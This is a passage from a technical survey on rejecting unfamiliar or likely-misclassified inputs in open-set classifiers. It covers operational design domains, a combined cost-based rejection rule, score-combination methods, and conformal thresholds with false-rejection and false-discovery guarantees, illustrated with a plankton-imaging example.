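In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues reject putting an OOD detector in front of an ordinary classifier to let only familiar inputs through, because one of their own systems has to recognise objects in snow or fog. Such images are out of distribution relative to the training data, but an open-set classifier should still name the objects in them. A detector that flagged every snowy image would be working as designed, but it would stop the system from recognising objects in snow.

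So a high OOD score alone is not a reason to reject an input, because the score cannot show whether the system is supposed to work in those conditions. Safety engineers settle this in advance by specifying an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should operate. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They separate images taken outside the specified conditions from images that meet the specification but differ from the training data. Fog thicker than the specification allows is a reason to reject an image, but the model may still work in permitted fog that is missing from the training images.

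Builders can often check the specified conditions without an OOD score. Dario and colleagues mention using the data recorded with each image, and a plankton laboratory could use a reading of how cloudy the water is.

### Judging rejection by wrong labels

Conditions usually change gradually, which makes "unfamiliar" hard to define. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step is obviously the one where the images become out of distribution. Rejecting every image at the first step would discard about four correct labels for every wrong one.

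Guérin and colleagues propose that a monitor should instead reject exactly those inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which they call "out of model scope". This target is unambiguous, and anyone with labelled test data can compute it by comparing predictions with labels. Dang and colleagues later adopted it for their threshold experiments.

To see how far the targets differ, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every other image. They tested it with two network designs on 27 combinations of known and OOD images, which covered new classes, altered conditions and deliberate attacks. Even with new classes, the perfect detector accepted more than 7% of the mislabelled images in most cases, because the classifier also mislabelled known images. With altered conditions and attacks, it accepted a larger share of them and also rejected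 many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The 7% figure depends on the mix of images in the test. The plankton classifier described earlier mislabels 3.4% of known images. If 1% of 10,000 images belonged to unknown classes, it would mislabel about 337 known images and, without a rejection rule, all 100 unknown ones. A perfect detector of unknown classes would then prevent only 23% of the wrong labels. If half the images belonged to unknown classes, it would prevent 97%. The rarer unknown classes are, the more a builder who cares about wrong labels has to consider errors on known images.

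The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside them. It caught the largest share of wrong labels but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. The target even affects how to build a monitor. When the researchers left misclassified training images out of the boxes, the average share of wrong labels caught rose from 75% to 77%, with little change in the share of rejections that were justified.

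Wrong labels are not always the best target, however. They depend on the classifier, so retraining it changes which inputs the monitor should reject. This target also groups the bivalve with the awkwardly placed *Daphnia*. This is harmless if one biologist checks all the rejected images, but a nuisance if the laboratory wants to search them for species new to the region.

### What a classifier's scores measure

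Most builders will use a score from the classifier itself, whatever they want it to reject. Li and colleagues argue that these scores measure the wrong thing. Distance scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, but neither measures whether the input comes from a known class.

Their simplest failure case is a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its training did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs. The features of dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537.

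Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues took features from models trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to separate known from unknown images, using examples of both. Even with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of unknown classes. They call this shortfall irreducible for any method based on those features, which is too strong because a non-linear method might separate the groups better. They also found that keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given set of unknowns raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so someone with no examples of the unknowns cannot tell which directions to keep.

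Confidence scores work poorly on ambiguous known images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have more than one reasonable label, and the scores separated these from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models also gave some unknown images confident labels, and on photographs of striped textures the scores did no better than chance. On average over 14 models, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones.

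Whether one of the paper's examples counts as a failure depends on what the classifier should reject. A language model was trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of known examples also accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting its examples is correct if the goal is to reject unknown classes. If the goal is to reject examples the model would mislabel, whether accepting them is correct depends on how many the model gets right.

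The objection about ambiguity is also somewhat weaker when the classifier is meant to reject known inputs that it would mislabel. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that confusing a known input with an unknown one does not matter if the classifier would have mislabelled the known input anyway. This is a reasonable defence of rejecting ambiguous images, but it does not address dogs that the classifier confidently calls cats.

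Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images, improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on known objects in altered conditions by over 10%. Adding an "other" class worked only for unknowns similar to its training examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. They advise estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That probability depends on how common such an input is among unknowns compared with knowns. The same ratio appears in the best rule for rejecting unknown classes and wrong labels together.

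### Deriving the combined rule

Let $a$ be the loss from assigning a known input to the wrong known class, $b$ the loss from a false rejection and $c$ the loss from a false acceptance. Correct decisions have zero loss. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the classifier mislabels input $x$ if $x$ comes from a known class. As before, $\pi$ is the prevalence of unknown inputs, but $p_K(x)$ and $p_U(x)$ are now the densities of known and unknown inputs rather than of their scores.

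Known inputs like $x$ turn up in proportion to $(1-\pi)\,p_K(x)$, and unknown ones in proportion to $\pi\, p_U(x)$. Accepting all of them costs

$$(1-\pi)\,p_K(x)\,a\,e(x) + \pi\, p_U(x)\,c$$

and rejecting all of them costs $(1-\pi)\,p_K(x)\,b$. Rejection is cheaper when the first amount exceeds the second. Dividing both by $(1-\pi)\,p_K(x)$ gives the combined rule, which is to reject when

$$a\,e(x) + c\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_U(x)}{p_K(x)} > b$$

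In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) prove that this form is optimal. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive the same rule, with different notation, in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. Setting $a = 0$ recovers the earlier rule for unknown classes alone.

If there are no unknown inputs, $\pi = 0$ and the second term vanishes. What remains is Chow's rule, the classical rule for a closed set of classes:

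$$\text{reject when } e(x) > \frac{b}{a}$$

If a wrong label is five times as bad as a false rejection, the classifier should reject an input $x$ whenever its chance of being wrong, $e(x)$, exceeds 20%. The MSP score, one minus the winning probability, estimates $e(x)$, so putting a threshold on it is an attempt to apply Chow's rule.

Suppose that $a = 5$, $b = 1$, $c = 20$ and 2% of images come from unknown classes. The instrument delivers an image that the classifier calls a copepod with probability 0.90, and this probability is accurate for known images, so $e(x) = 0.10$. Such images are also 1.5 times as common among unknown inputs as among known ones. The left-hand side of the combined rule is

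$$5 \times 0.10 + 20 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 1.5 = 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11$$

This exceeds 1, so the classifier should reject the image. Neither term would have been enough on its own, so separate checks for ambiguity and novelty would both have accepted the image. If only 1% of images were unknown, the second term would fall to 0.30 and the classifier should accept the image.

The table applies the rule, with the original 2%, to three other images.

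| Image | $e(x)$ | $p_U(x)/p_K(x)$ | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear copepod | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | Accept |
| *Daphnia* that might be a copepod | 0.40 | 0.5 | 2.00 + 0.20 = 2.20 | Reject |
| Bubble that resembles a copepod | 0.02 | 30 | 0.10 + 12.24 = 12.34 | Reject |

Some changes to the costs keep the form of the rule. Franc and colleagues allow a cost for correctly rejecting an unknown input, such as the time a biologist spends looking at it, and subtract this from $c$. Xia and Bouganis assign no cost to rejecting a known input that the classifier would have mislabelled. Rejecting a known input then costs $b\,(1-e(x))$ instead of $b$, which has the same effect as replacing $a$ with $a + b$.

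The rule also covers the case of snow and fog. The density $p_K(x)$ describes known inputs as they occur in use, so if known objects will appear in snow, $p_K$ is reasonably high for snowy images and the second term can be small. An estimate of $p_K$ from fair-weather training data would be far too low for these images, and the rule would reject them because of the snow, even though their classes are known.

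### Why one score is not enough

The two terms of the rule can vary independently, as the bubble and the ambiguous *Daphnia* show. A score that captures only one will therefore fail on some inputs, whatever the threshold.

Softmax confidence can even be higher for an image that is probably from an unknown class than for one that is certainly from a known class. Suppose an image has a 30% chance of showing a copepod, a 10% chance of showing some other known class and a 60% chance of showing something unknown. A classifier trained only on the known classes divides all the probability among them, so at best it assigns copepod a probability of $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$. If a second image has a 70% chance of showing a copepod and a 30% chance of showing another known class, the classifier assigns copepod 0.70. MSP therefore scores the second image as more unusual than the first.

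Narasimhan and colleagues give an extreme case of this problem, where all known classes are equally likely for every image. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is then the same for every image, whether the chance of an unknown class is 1% or 99%, so no threshold on MSP can work. They note that the maximum logit can also fail, since it contains no information about the unknowns.

The failure also occurs in real networks. Xia and Bouganis trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and separately measured how well scores distinguish correctly classified known images from unknown images and from misclassified known images. Energy was slightly better than MSP on unknown images, with an average AUROC of 0.92 against 0.91, but much worse on misclassified known images, at 0.82 against 0.90.

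They suggest that energy does well on ordinary OOD tests partly because of this weakness. Those tests count a mislabelled image from a known class as one the detector should accept, so a score that rates the image as familiar gets a better result. A builder who wants to prevent wrong labels would consider the same behaviour a fault.

### Two-score methods

A natural solution is to take one score that is good at finding wrong labels and another that is good at finding unknown classes. The method of Xia and Bouganis, called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), multiplies them. Let $v(x)$ be the number of standard deviations by which the second score exceeds its average on known images. With their default settings and MSP as the first score, the combined score is

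$$s_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = s_{\text{MSP}}(x)\,\left(1 + e^{\,v(x)-3}\right)$$

For an input with an average second score, the factor in brackets is 1.05, so the result depends almost entirely on MSP. The factor rises to 2 when the second score is three standard deviations above average, and to 8.4 at five. Setting up the combined score requires only known examples.

They tried a second score based on the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside the main directions in which known images vary. With one network design, this raised the average AUROC for unknown images from 0.910 to 0.926. SIRC lowered the AUROC for detecting mislabelled known images by less than 0.002 across the designs and variants they tested. Even a bad second score did little harm. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the second score alone had an AUROC of 0.38, worse than chance, but adding it to MSP reduced the AUROC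 only from 0.958 to 0.955.

The combined rule adds its two terms instead of multiplying them. It can therefore reject an input for novelty alone, even if the chance of a wrong label is zero. The SIRC score for such an input is zero. Franc and colleagues tested an additive score on an artificial problem with three overlapping known classes, where the exact densities were available. The classifier had to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. With the density ratio alone, it mislabelled 15.7% of the known inputs it accepted. With the best weighted sum of $e(x)$ and the density ratio, this fell to 13.3%. With $e(x)$ alone, it could not meet both limits. The density ratio's AUROC was as high as the sum's, so AUROC did not reveal the difference.

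The gains in the same paper were smaller on real images, where the densities are unknown and existing scores must replace the ideal ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones, 0.676% of accepted known images had wrong labels under MSP, 0.665% under a nearest-neighbour distance score and 0.652% under a weighted sum of the two. The gain over the distance score is about one accepted image in 7,700. The comparison also favours the sum, because Franc and colleagues chose the weight and threshold on the same labelled images they used to measure performance. Some of their results contradict their statement that their two sums beat the other methods in all metrics. For example, with handwritten digits as the known classes and pictures of clothing as the unknown ones, a single score called ReAct had a higher AUROC than either sum.

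Narasimhan and colleagues found that the performance of an additive rule depends heavily on the second score. They measured the average loss on accepted inputs over a range of rejection rates. With ImageNet as the known classes, an additive rule using the same kind of leftover-feature score as SIRC had the lowest loss on five of eight sets of unknown images. On medical images of colorectal tissue, for example, its loss was 0.149, against 0.161 for the better version of SIRC and 0.218 for MSP. But when they replaced the second score with one based on the size of the feature vector, the additive rule did worse than MSP alone on all eight sets. When the scores are added, a bad second score can cause a rejection by itself, which SIRC largely prevents.

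*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) separates how the scores are combined from how good they are. Franc and colleagues estimated the density ratio by training on known images and an unlabelled mixture, half of which was unknown images from the same source as the test set. The table gives their combined cost, averaged over different rates of accepting known inputs, on the set of unknowns that MSP handled worst.

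| Method | Second score | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | None | 17.5% |
| SIRC | Best existing score | 17.0% |
| Weighted sum | Best existing score | 17.4% |
| SIRC | Learned density ratio | 14.3% |
| Weighted sum | Learned density ratio | 6.4% |

Multiplying and adding existing scores gave similar results here, and neither improved much on MSP. The weighted sum was far better when it used a good estimate of the density ratio. This result supports the theory, but few builders will have such favourable data. *SCOD* extends the previous section's impossibility results to this problem, proving that known data alone cannot guarantee a nearly optimal rule. Its method also has to assume that the distribution of unknown inputs is not a mixture containing the known distribution. This assumption rules out the ambiguity described earlier, in which half of the unknown plankton images scored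 just like known ones.

A builder who has only data from the known classes should therefore probably start with MSP or SIRC. The weighted sum becomes attractive if the builder also has a representative sample of inputs from actual use.

### Stating costs or setting a ceiling

The combined rule needs values for $a$, $b$ and $c$. Franc and colleagues point out that these are often hard to supply because the costs come in different units. A false rejection may take a minute of a biologist's time, while a false acceptance damages a long-term record of the Baltic. Using costs is practical when both errors can be measured in the same unit, such as hours of work or money, and the builder can roughly estimate the prevalence.

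A builder who maximises the share of inputs handled correctly, without stating any costs, is implicitly setting $a = b = c$. Cruz and colleagues think that engineers usually want overall accuracy, and that most applications are not security-sensitive enough to need very low false acceptance rates. But with equal costs, a label that is probably wrong is almost never a reason to reject, because Chow's rule would require the chance of error to exceed 100%.

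The alternative is to set an upper limit on one error and minimise the others. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule still adds $e(x)$ to a multiple of the density ratio and compares the sum with a threshold. Only the method for finding the multiple and the threshold changes.

A ceiling on false acceptances implies how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection, just as the convention of accepting 95% of known inputs did in the previous section. In the normal model used there, a 5% ceiling puts the threshold at 0.36 and rejects 36% of known inputs. At a prevalence of 10%, this threshold is the best one only if a false acceptance is about 33 times as bad as a false rejection. At a prevalence of 1%, it would have to be about 360 times as bad. Calculating this ratio is a useful check on a ceiling that someone chose because it was a round number.

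It may be impossible to meet limits on both false rejections and false acceptances. In the same model, any threshold that keeps false rejections below 5% accepts at least 36% of unknown inputs, so it cannot also keep false acceptances below 20%. The builder then has to relax a limit or find a better score.

Several quantities can serve as the ceiling or floor, and they differ in the data they require.

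| What the builder fixes | What it takes to check | Where it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Highest false rejection rate | Known examples | Users will tolerate only so many needless rejections |
| Highest false acceptance rate | Representative unknown examples | A safety or security rule sets the limit |
| Highest share of all inputs rejected | Unlabelled inputs from use | People can review only so many rejected inputs |
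| Lowest share of known inputs among those accepted | Unknown examples and the prevalence | Accepted inputs feed a database that must stay clean |

Narasimhan and colleagues limit the share of all inputs that can be rejected and assign a relative penalty to accepting unknowns. The limit suits a laboratory with one biologist, who can count the rejected images without knowing which of them are unknown. However, it becomes a problem when unknowns become more common. If the rule may reject only 5% of images and 10% come from unknown classes, even a perfect detector must accept half of the unknowns.

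In their 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues instead limit the false rejection rate and give false acceptances a relative weight. Their formulation does not depend on prevalence, which is often unknown and changes over time. Choosing the weight still requires a judgement about the unknowns, but a builder can set and check the limit on false rejections with known-class data alone.

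## Setting the threshold from known-class data

The usual way to limit false rejections is to compute the OOD scores of many examples from known classes, set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, and reject any input that scores above it. This rule rejects 5% of the examples used to set the threshold. If new inputs from known classes have similarly distributed scores, it will reject about 5% of them too.

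Papers differ in where they set the threshold and which known-class examples they use to set it. *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (Hassen and Chan, 2018), which sorts malicious software into families, uses the 99th percentile of the training scores, treating 1% of the training examples as noise. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts from the most unusual score in the training set and shifts it by an adjustable constant. *Open-Set RF Fingerprinting via Improved Prototype Learning* (2023), which identifies radio transmitters by their signals, sets the threshold one standard deviation from the average score of correctly classified validation examples. If those scores are normally distributed, this threshold rejects 16% of the examples, and one set at 1.645 standard deviations would reject 5%.

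### Why training scores mislead

A model fits its training examples, so it tends to score them as more familiar than new examples of the same classes. This is clearest when the score is the distance to the nearest training image. Every training image is its own nearest neighbour, so its score is zero. The 95th percentile of the training scores is therefore also zero, and a threshold set there rejects every new image that is not an exact copy of a training image.

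The Mahalanobis score has the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose a class has 1,000 training images with 500 normally distributed features, and the mean and covariance matrix are estimated from these images. The training images' scores average about 500, but new images from the same class average about 1,000, because the estimated covariance matrix also fits accidental patterns in the training images. A threshold that rejects 5% of the training images then rejects practically every new one. With 100,000 training images, the averages are about 500 and 503, and a threshold set the same way rejects about 6% of new images.

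AUROC may not reveal the problem. If all new images, known and unknown, score higher than the training images by the same amount, a threshold taken from the training scores becomes too strict, but the AUROC does not change. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) fitted part of their score to training images and then to held-out images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknowns, the AUROC was 0.948 when they used training images and 0.946 when they used held-out images. These similar values do not rule out such a shift.

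The threshold should be chosen using a calibration set of known examples that played no part in building the score. This excludes the training images and any held-out examples used to build the score. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) uses held-out scores during training to decide how far from the known data to place artificial outliers. The network then adapts to those outliers, so the method keeps a second calibration set for the final threshold. Bomatter and colleagues likewise use half of their held-out images to put two statistics on a common scale and the other half to set the threshold.

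The calibration set should also include known examples that the classifier gets wrong. The plankton classifier mislabels 3.4% of known images. If a builder sets the threshold to reject 5% of the known images that the classifier labels correctly, and all the mislabeled images score above that threshold, the rule will reject 8.2% of known images rather than the 5% that the builder chose. Some of these rejections may be welcome because they prevent wrong labels.

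### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's scores into decisions with guaranteed error rates. Applied to the percentile recipe, it changes very little in the calculation but makes it possible to prove a limit on false rejections. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of the calibration examples. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

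and the rule rejects $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false rejection rate. The p-value is roughly the share of known inputs that look at least as unusual as $x$. The extra 1 counts $x$ itself.

The proof needs one assumption, called exchangeability: if $x$ comes from a known class, every ordering of the calibration examples and $x$ is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this. Now rank all $n+1$ scores from highest to lowest. Without ties, $x$ is equally likely to occupy each of the $n+1$ places, and its p-value is its place divided by $n+1$. Therefore

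$$P(p(x) \le \alpha \mid \text{known}) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ means rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes rejection less likely. If inputs in use differ from the calibration examples, for instance because the laboratory has changed its camera, the assumption fails and so does the guarantee.

With 199 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule rejects $x$ when $1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}$ is at most 10. At most nine calibration scores can then be at least as high as $s(x)$, so the rule rejects $x$ when $s(x)$ is above the tenth-largest calibration score. The probability of rejecting a new known-class input is 10/200, or exactly 5%.

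An ordinary percentile function gives nearly the same threshold as the conformal method for large calibration sets, but its threshold can be too strict for small ones. With 19 scores, NumPy's default function puts the 95th percentile just above the second-largest score, so it rejects between 5% and 10% of known inputs on average. The conformal threshold is the largest score, which rejects 5% on average.

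The proof does not use any property of the score. Random scores would have the same guarantee, but they would also reject only 5% of unknown inputs.

### How far off one calibration set can be

The 5% limit is an average over many possible calibration sets. A laboratory that sets its threshold once and uses it for years relies on a single calibration set, so its actual false rejection rate may be higher or lower than 5%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a result by Vovk to describe exactly how this rate varies between calibration sets.

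Replace each calibration score with the share of all known inputs that score higher. For a continuous score, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the tenth largest of 199 scores, the true false rejection rate is the tenth smallest of the 199 shares. This has a Beta(10, 190) distribution, and the general form is

$$\text{FR} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

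With 199 calibration examples, the true rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. It is between roughly 3% and 8% for about 90% of calibration sets, and above 5% for 46% of all sets.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the distribution on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set $\alpha$ at 10% and measured each threshold's false rejection rate on the remaining photographs. The rates varied around 10% much as the formula predicts, which for sets of this size means a standard deviation of 0.3 points. (The inequality in their printed p-value formula points the wrong way for a score that is higher for unusual inputs. Anyone who copied it would reject the most familiar images.)

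A builder who wants to control more than the average false rejection rate can choose a more lenient threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to use the Beta distribution to find one that keeps the rate below $\alpha$ with a chosen probability. With 199 examples, setting the threshold at the sixth-largest score instead of the tenth-largest keeps the true rate below 5% for 94% of calibration sets and lowers the average rate to 3%. The next table shows the same calculation for other calibration set sizes.

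| Calibration examples | Threshold for 5% on average | Standard deviation of the true rate | Threshold for at most 5% with 90% confidence | Average rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest score | 4.8 points | None | – |
| 99 | 5th largest | 2.2 points | 2nd largest | 2.0% |
| 199 | 10th largest | 1.5 points | 6th largest | 3.0% |
| 999 | 50th largest | 0.7 points | 41st largest | 4.1% |
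| 9,999 | 500th largest | 0.2 points | 472nd largest | 4.7% |

With fewer than 45 examples, no threshold within the range of the calibration scores gives 90% confidence. Stricter limits on false rejection require more data. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 examples, a rule that aims for a 1% false-rejection rate may well have a true rate above 1.5%.

These thresholds require the builder to choose $\alpha$ before looking at the scores. Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that remain valid, with high probability, for every threshold at once, so the builder can choose $\alpha$ after seeing the scores. For 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038.

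Some published guarantees are much looser than necessary. Bomatter and colleagues split their calibration set in half and prove a bound that, with 5,000 images and 90% confidence, allows a nominal 5% rate to be as high as 18%. But the half used to set the threshold is not used to build the score, so the Beta distribution applies to it directly. With a conformal threshold set from those 2,500 images, the actual rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points.

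### One threshold per class

An overall rejection rate of 5% for known images can hide large differences between classes. Suppose 90% of known images show copepods and 10% show bristle worms, and the rule rejects 2% of the copepod images and 32% of the bristle worm images. The overall rate is 5%, but it would rise to 17% if bristle worms made up half of the known images and the rejection rate for each class stayed the same.

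Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, avoid this by running a separate test for each class. Let $s_k(x)$ measure how unusual $x$ would be as a member of class $k$, for example by its distance from the average member. The p-value for class $k$ uses only the $n_k$ calibration examples from that class:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i \text{ in class } k : s_k(x_i) \ge s_k(x)\}}{n_k + 1}$$

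The method keeps every class whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$ and rejects the input if no class remains. A bristle worm has at most an $\alpha$ chance of getting a p-value of $\alpha$ or less for its own class, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the method rejects no more than 5% of bristle worms on average, however common they are. If several classes remain, the method returns all of them, and a builder who needs a single class can choose the most probable one.

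Comparing each image only with the threshold of its predicted class loses the guarantee. A *Daphnia* that the classifier mistakes for a copepod would have to pass the copepod test, whose threshold does not limit how often true *Daphnia* fail. The method of Guan and Tibshirani tests the image against every class, so it can still pass as a *Daphnia*. The drawback is that the rule rejects an unknown image only if it fails every test, so each additional class gives the image another chance of being accepted.

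The choice of $s_k$ affects how many unknowns the rule catches. When unlabelled inputs from deployment are available, Guan and Tibshirani's method trains one classifier per class to distinguish that class's members from those inputs. An input then looks unusual for a class if inputs like it are much more common in deployment than among the class's members. The method trains the classifiers on one half of the data and computes the p-values on the other, then swaps the halves. The guarantee for known classes holds even if the classifiers are poor.

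Rare classes cause a more serious problem. The smallest possible value of $p_k$ is $1/(n_k+1)$, so a class with fewer than 19 calibration examples can never have a $p_k$ as low as 0.05, and it accepts every input. Since the rule rejects an input only when all classes do, one such class stops the rule from rejecting anything. The builder can collect more examples of the rare class or calibrate it together with similar classes. If classes are calibrated together, the guarantee covers the group and not each class within it.

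The evidence on whether separate thresholds improve accuracy is mixed. Hassen and Chan report that a single threshold was consistently more accurate. Small classes may be part of the reason. In one of their datasets, which had 986 malicious Android apps, the smallest families had about 40 apps each, and roughly 30 of those were used for training. The 99th percentile of 30 scores depends almost entirely on the one or two highest. Their training method also pulls the members of each class close together, which may leave little difference between classes for separate thresholds to correct.

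Kareinen and colleagues tested three recognition methods on plankton images and found that setting a separate threshold for each class raised average accuracy, although a single, well-chosen threshold could also do well. They set each class's threshold at the same quantile of that class's own scores. This requires no examples from unknown classes, and the quantile is the only number to choose.

One threshold is probably good enough for a builder who cares only about overall accuracy. Separate thresholds make more sense when losing most of a class would spoil the results, as in a survey of species, and each class has at least a hundred or so calibration examples. Even then, the advantage of the conformal version is its guarantee, not better decisions. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) compares conformal rules with rules whose thresholds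 were tuned on the calibration data, using face photographs for identity documents. The tuned rules had equal or lower error rates at similar rates of abstention, but they offered no guarantee for each class.

### Controlling errors in a batch

A plankton laboratory usually processes images in batches, and a biologist then checks the rejected ones. The biologist may care less about the share of known images that the rule rejects than about the share of rejected images that are known. These two shares can be very different. In a batch of 10,000 images with 1% from unknown classes, a rule with a 5% false rejection rate rejects 495 known images. Even if it also rejects all 100 unknown images, 83% of the rejected images are known.

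The expected share of known inputs among the rejected ones is called the false discovery rate. (If the rule rejects nothing, the share counts as zero.) The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level $q$. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ inputs in the batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

and rejects the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose a batch of ten images has p-values of 0.005, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.070, with the other six at 0.200 or above and well spread out. For $q = 0.2$, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and so on. The fourth p-value is below its limit and no later one is, so the procedure rejects four images. In a batch where only the 0.070 image looked at all unusual, its limit would be 0.02 and the procedure would accept it.

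The procedure was designed for independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every new image looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure's guarantee still holds under this form of dependence, in which the p-values tend to rise and fall together. Other procedures can fail, such as Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any unknowns. It should raise a false alarm in 5% of batches without unknowns, but it does so in about 20% when the batch is large and three times the size of the calibration set.

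A small calibration set can also make the procedure useless. With 199 calibration examples, no p-value is below 0.005, so in a batch of 10,000 images with $q = 0.2$, the procedure rejects either at least 250 images or none. If 1% of the images are unknown, even a score that perfectly separates known from unknown images gives the smallest p-value to only about 150 images, the 100 unknown ones and about 50 known ones. The procedure then usually rejects none. With 9,999 calibration examples, the minimum number of rejections falls from 250 to five.

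Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven standard datasets, using a version that also estimates the share of known inputs. Outliers made up 10% of each test set, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. Because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, they compared ordinary p-values with adjusted ones whose guarantee holds for most individual sets. The table shows results for four of the datasets. "Unlucky" means the false discovery rate that only one calibration set in ten exceeded.

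| Dataset | Unlucky rate, ordinary p-values | Outliers caught | Unlucky rate, adjusted p-values | Outliers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The adjustment barely reduced detections on the shuttle data, where the score separated the groups well, but it eliminated most of them on the digits. On ALOI, a collection of object images, both versions met the target but detected almost no outliers.

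### What known data cannot control

A rule can thus satisfy every guarantee above and still accept many unknowns. In the earlier normal model, the threshold that rejects 5% of known-class inputs accepts 36% of unknowns if their scores average 2, and 74% if their scores average 1.

A larger calibration set reduces only part of this uncertainty. With 199 examples, the threshold will usually fall between 1.4 and 1.9, so the false acceptance rate for $N(2,1)$ will be between 27% and 46%. With 9,999 examples, it will be close to 36%. But the false acceptance rate depends more on whether the unknown scores average 1 or 2, and we can't learn that from more known examples.

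Extra protection against false rejection also means accepting more unknowns. The 90%-confidence threshold for 199 examples rejects 3% of known inputs on average. In the normal model, a 3% false rejection rate requires a threshold of 1.88, which accepts 45% of unknowns from $N(2,1)$ instead of 36%. Karzanov and Detyniecki mention this drawback of conformal tests, and Bomatter and colleagues state that they cannot control false acceptance without assumptions about how unknown inputs relate to known ones.

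### When new classes resemble rare ones

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that new classes appear in use in the same way as they did during collection of the labelled data. This could be true of a face-recognition system that regularly receives photographs of new people and has only one labelled photograph of many of the others. Formally, the labelled examples and the new input with its label are exchangeable, and there may be infinitely many possible labels.

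Ordinary conformal classification returns a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided that every possible label occurs in the data. If new labels can appear, the set never includes them. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a Dirichlet process, a standard model in which the next example after $n$ others has a new label with probability $\theta/(\theta+n)$. If $\theta$ and $n$ are both 100, the next example has a 50% chance of having a new label, so a set that should contain the true label 90% of the time does so at most 50% of the time.

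Their solution is to allow the set to include a "joker", a symbol for any label not yet in the data. The joker stays in the set unless a test gives enough evidence that the label is not new. Let $M_1$ be the number of labels that occur exactly once among the $n$ labelled examples. The simplest p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 + M_1}{n+1}$$

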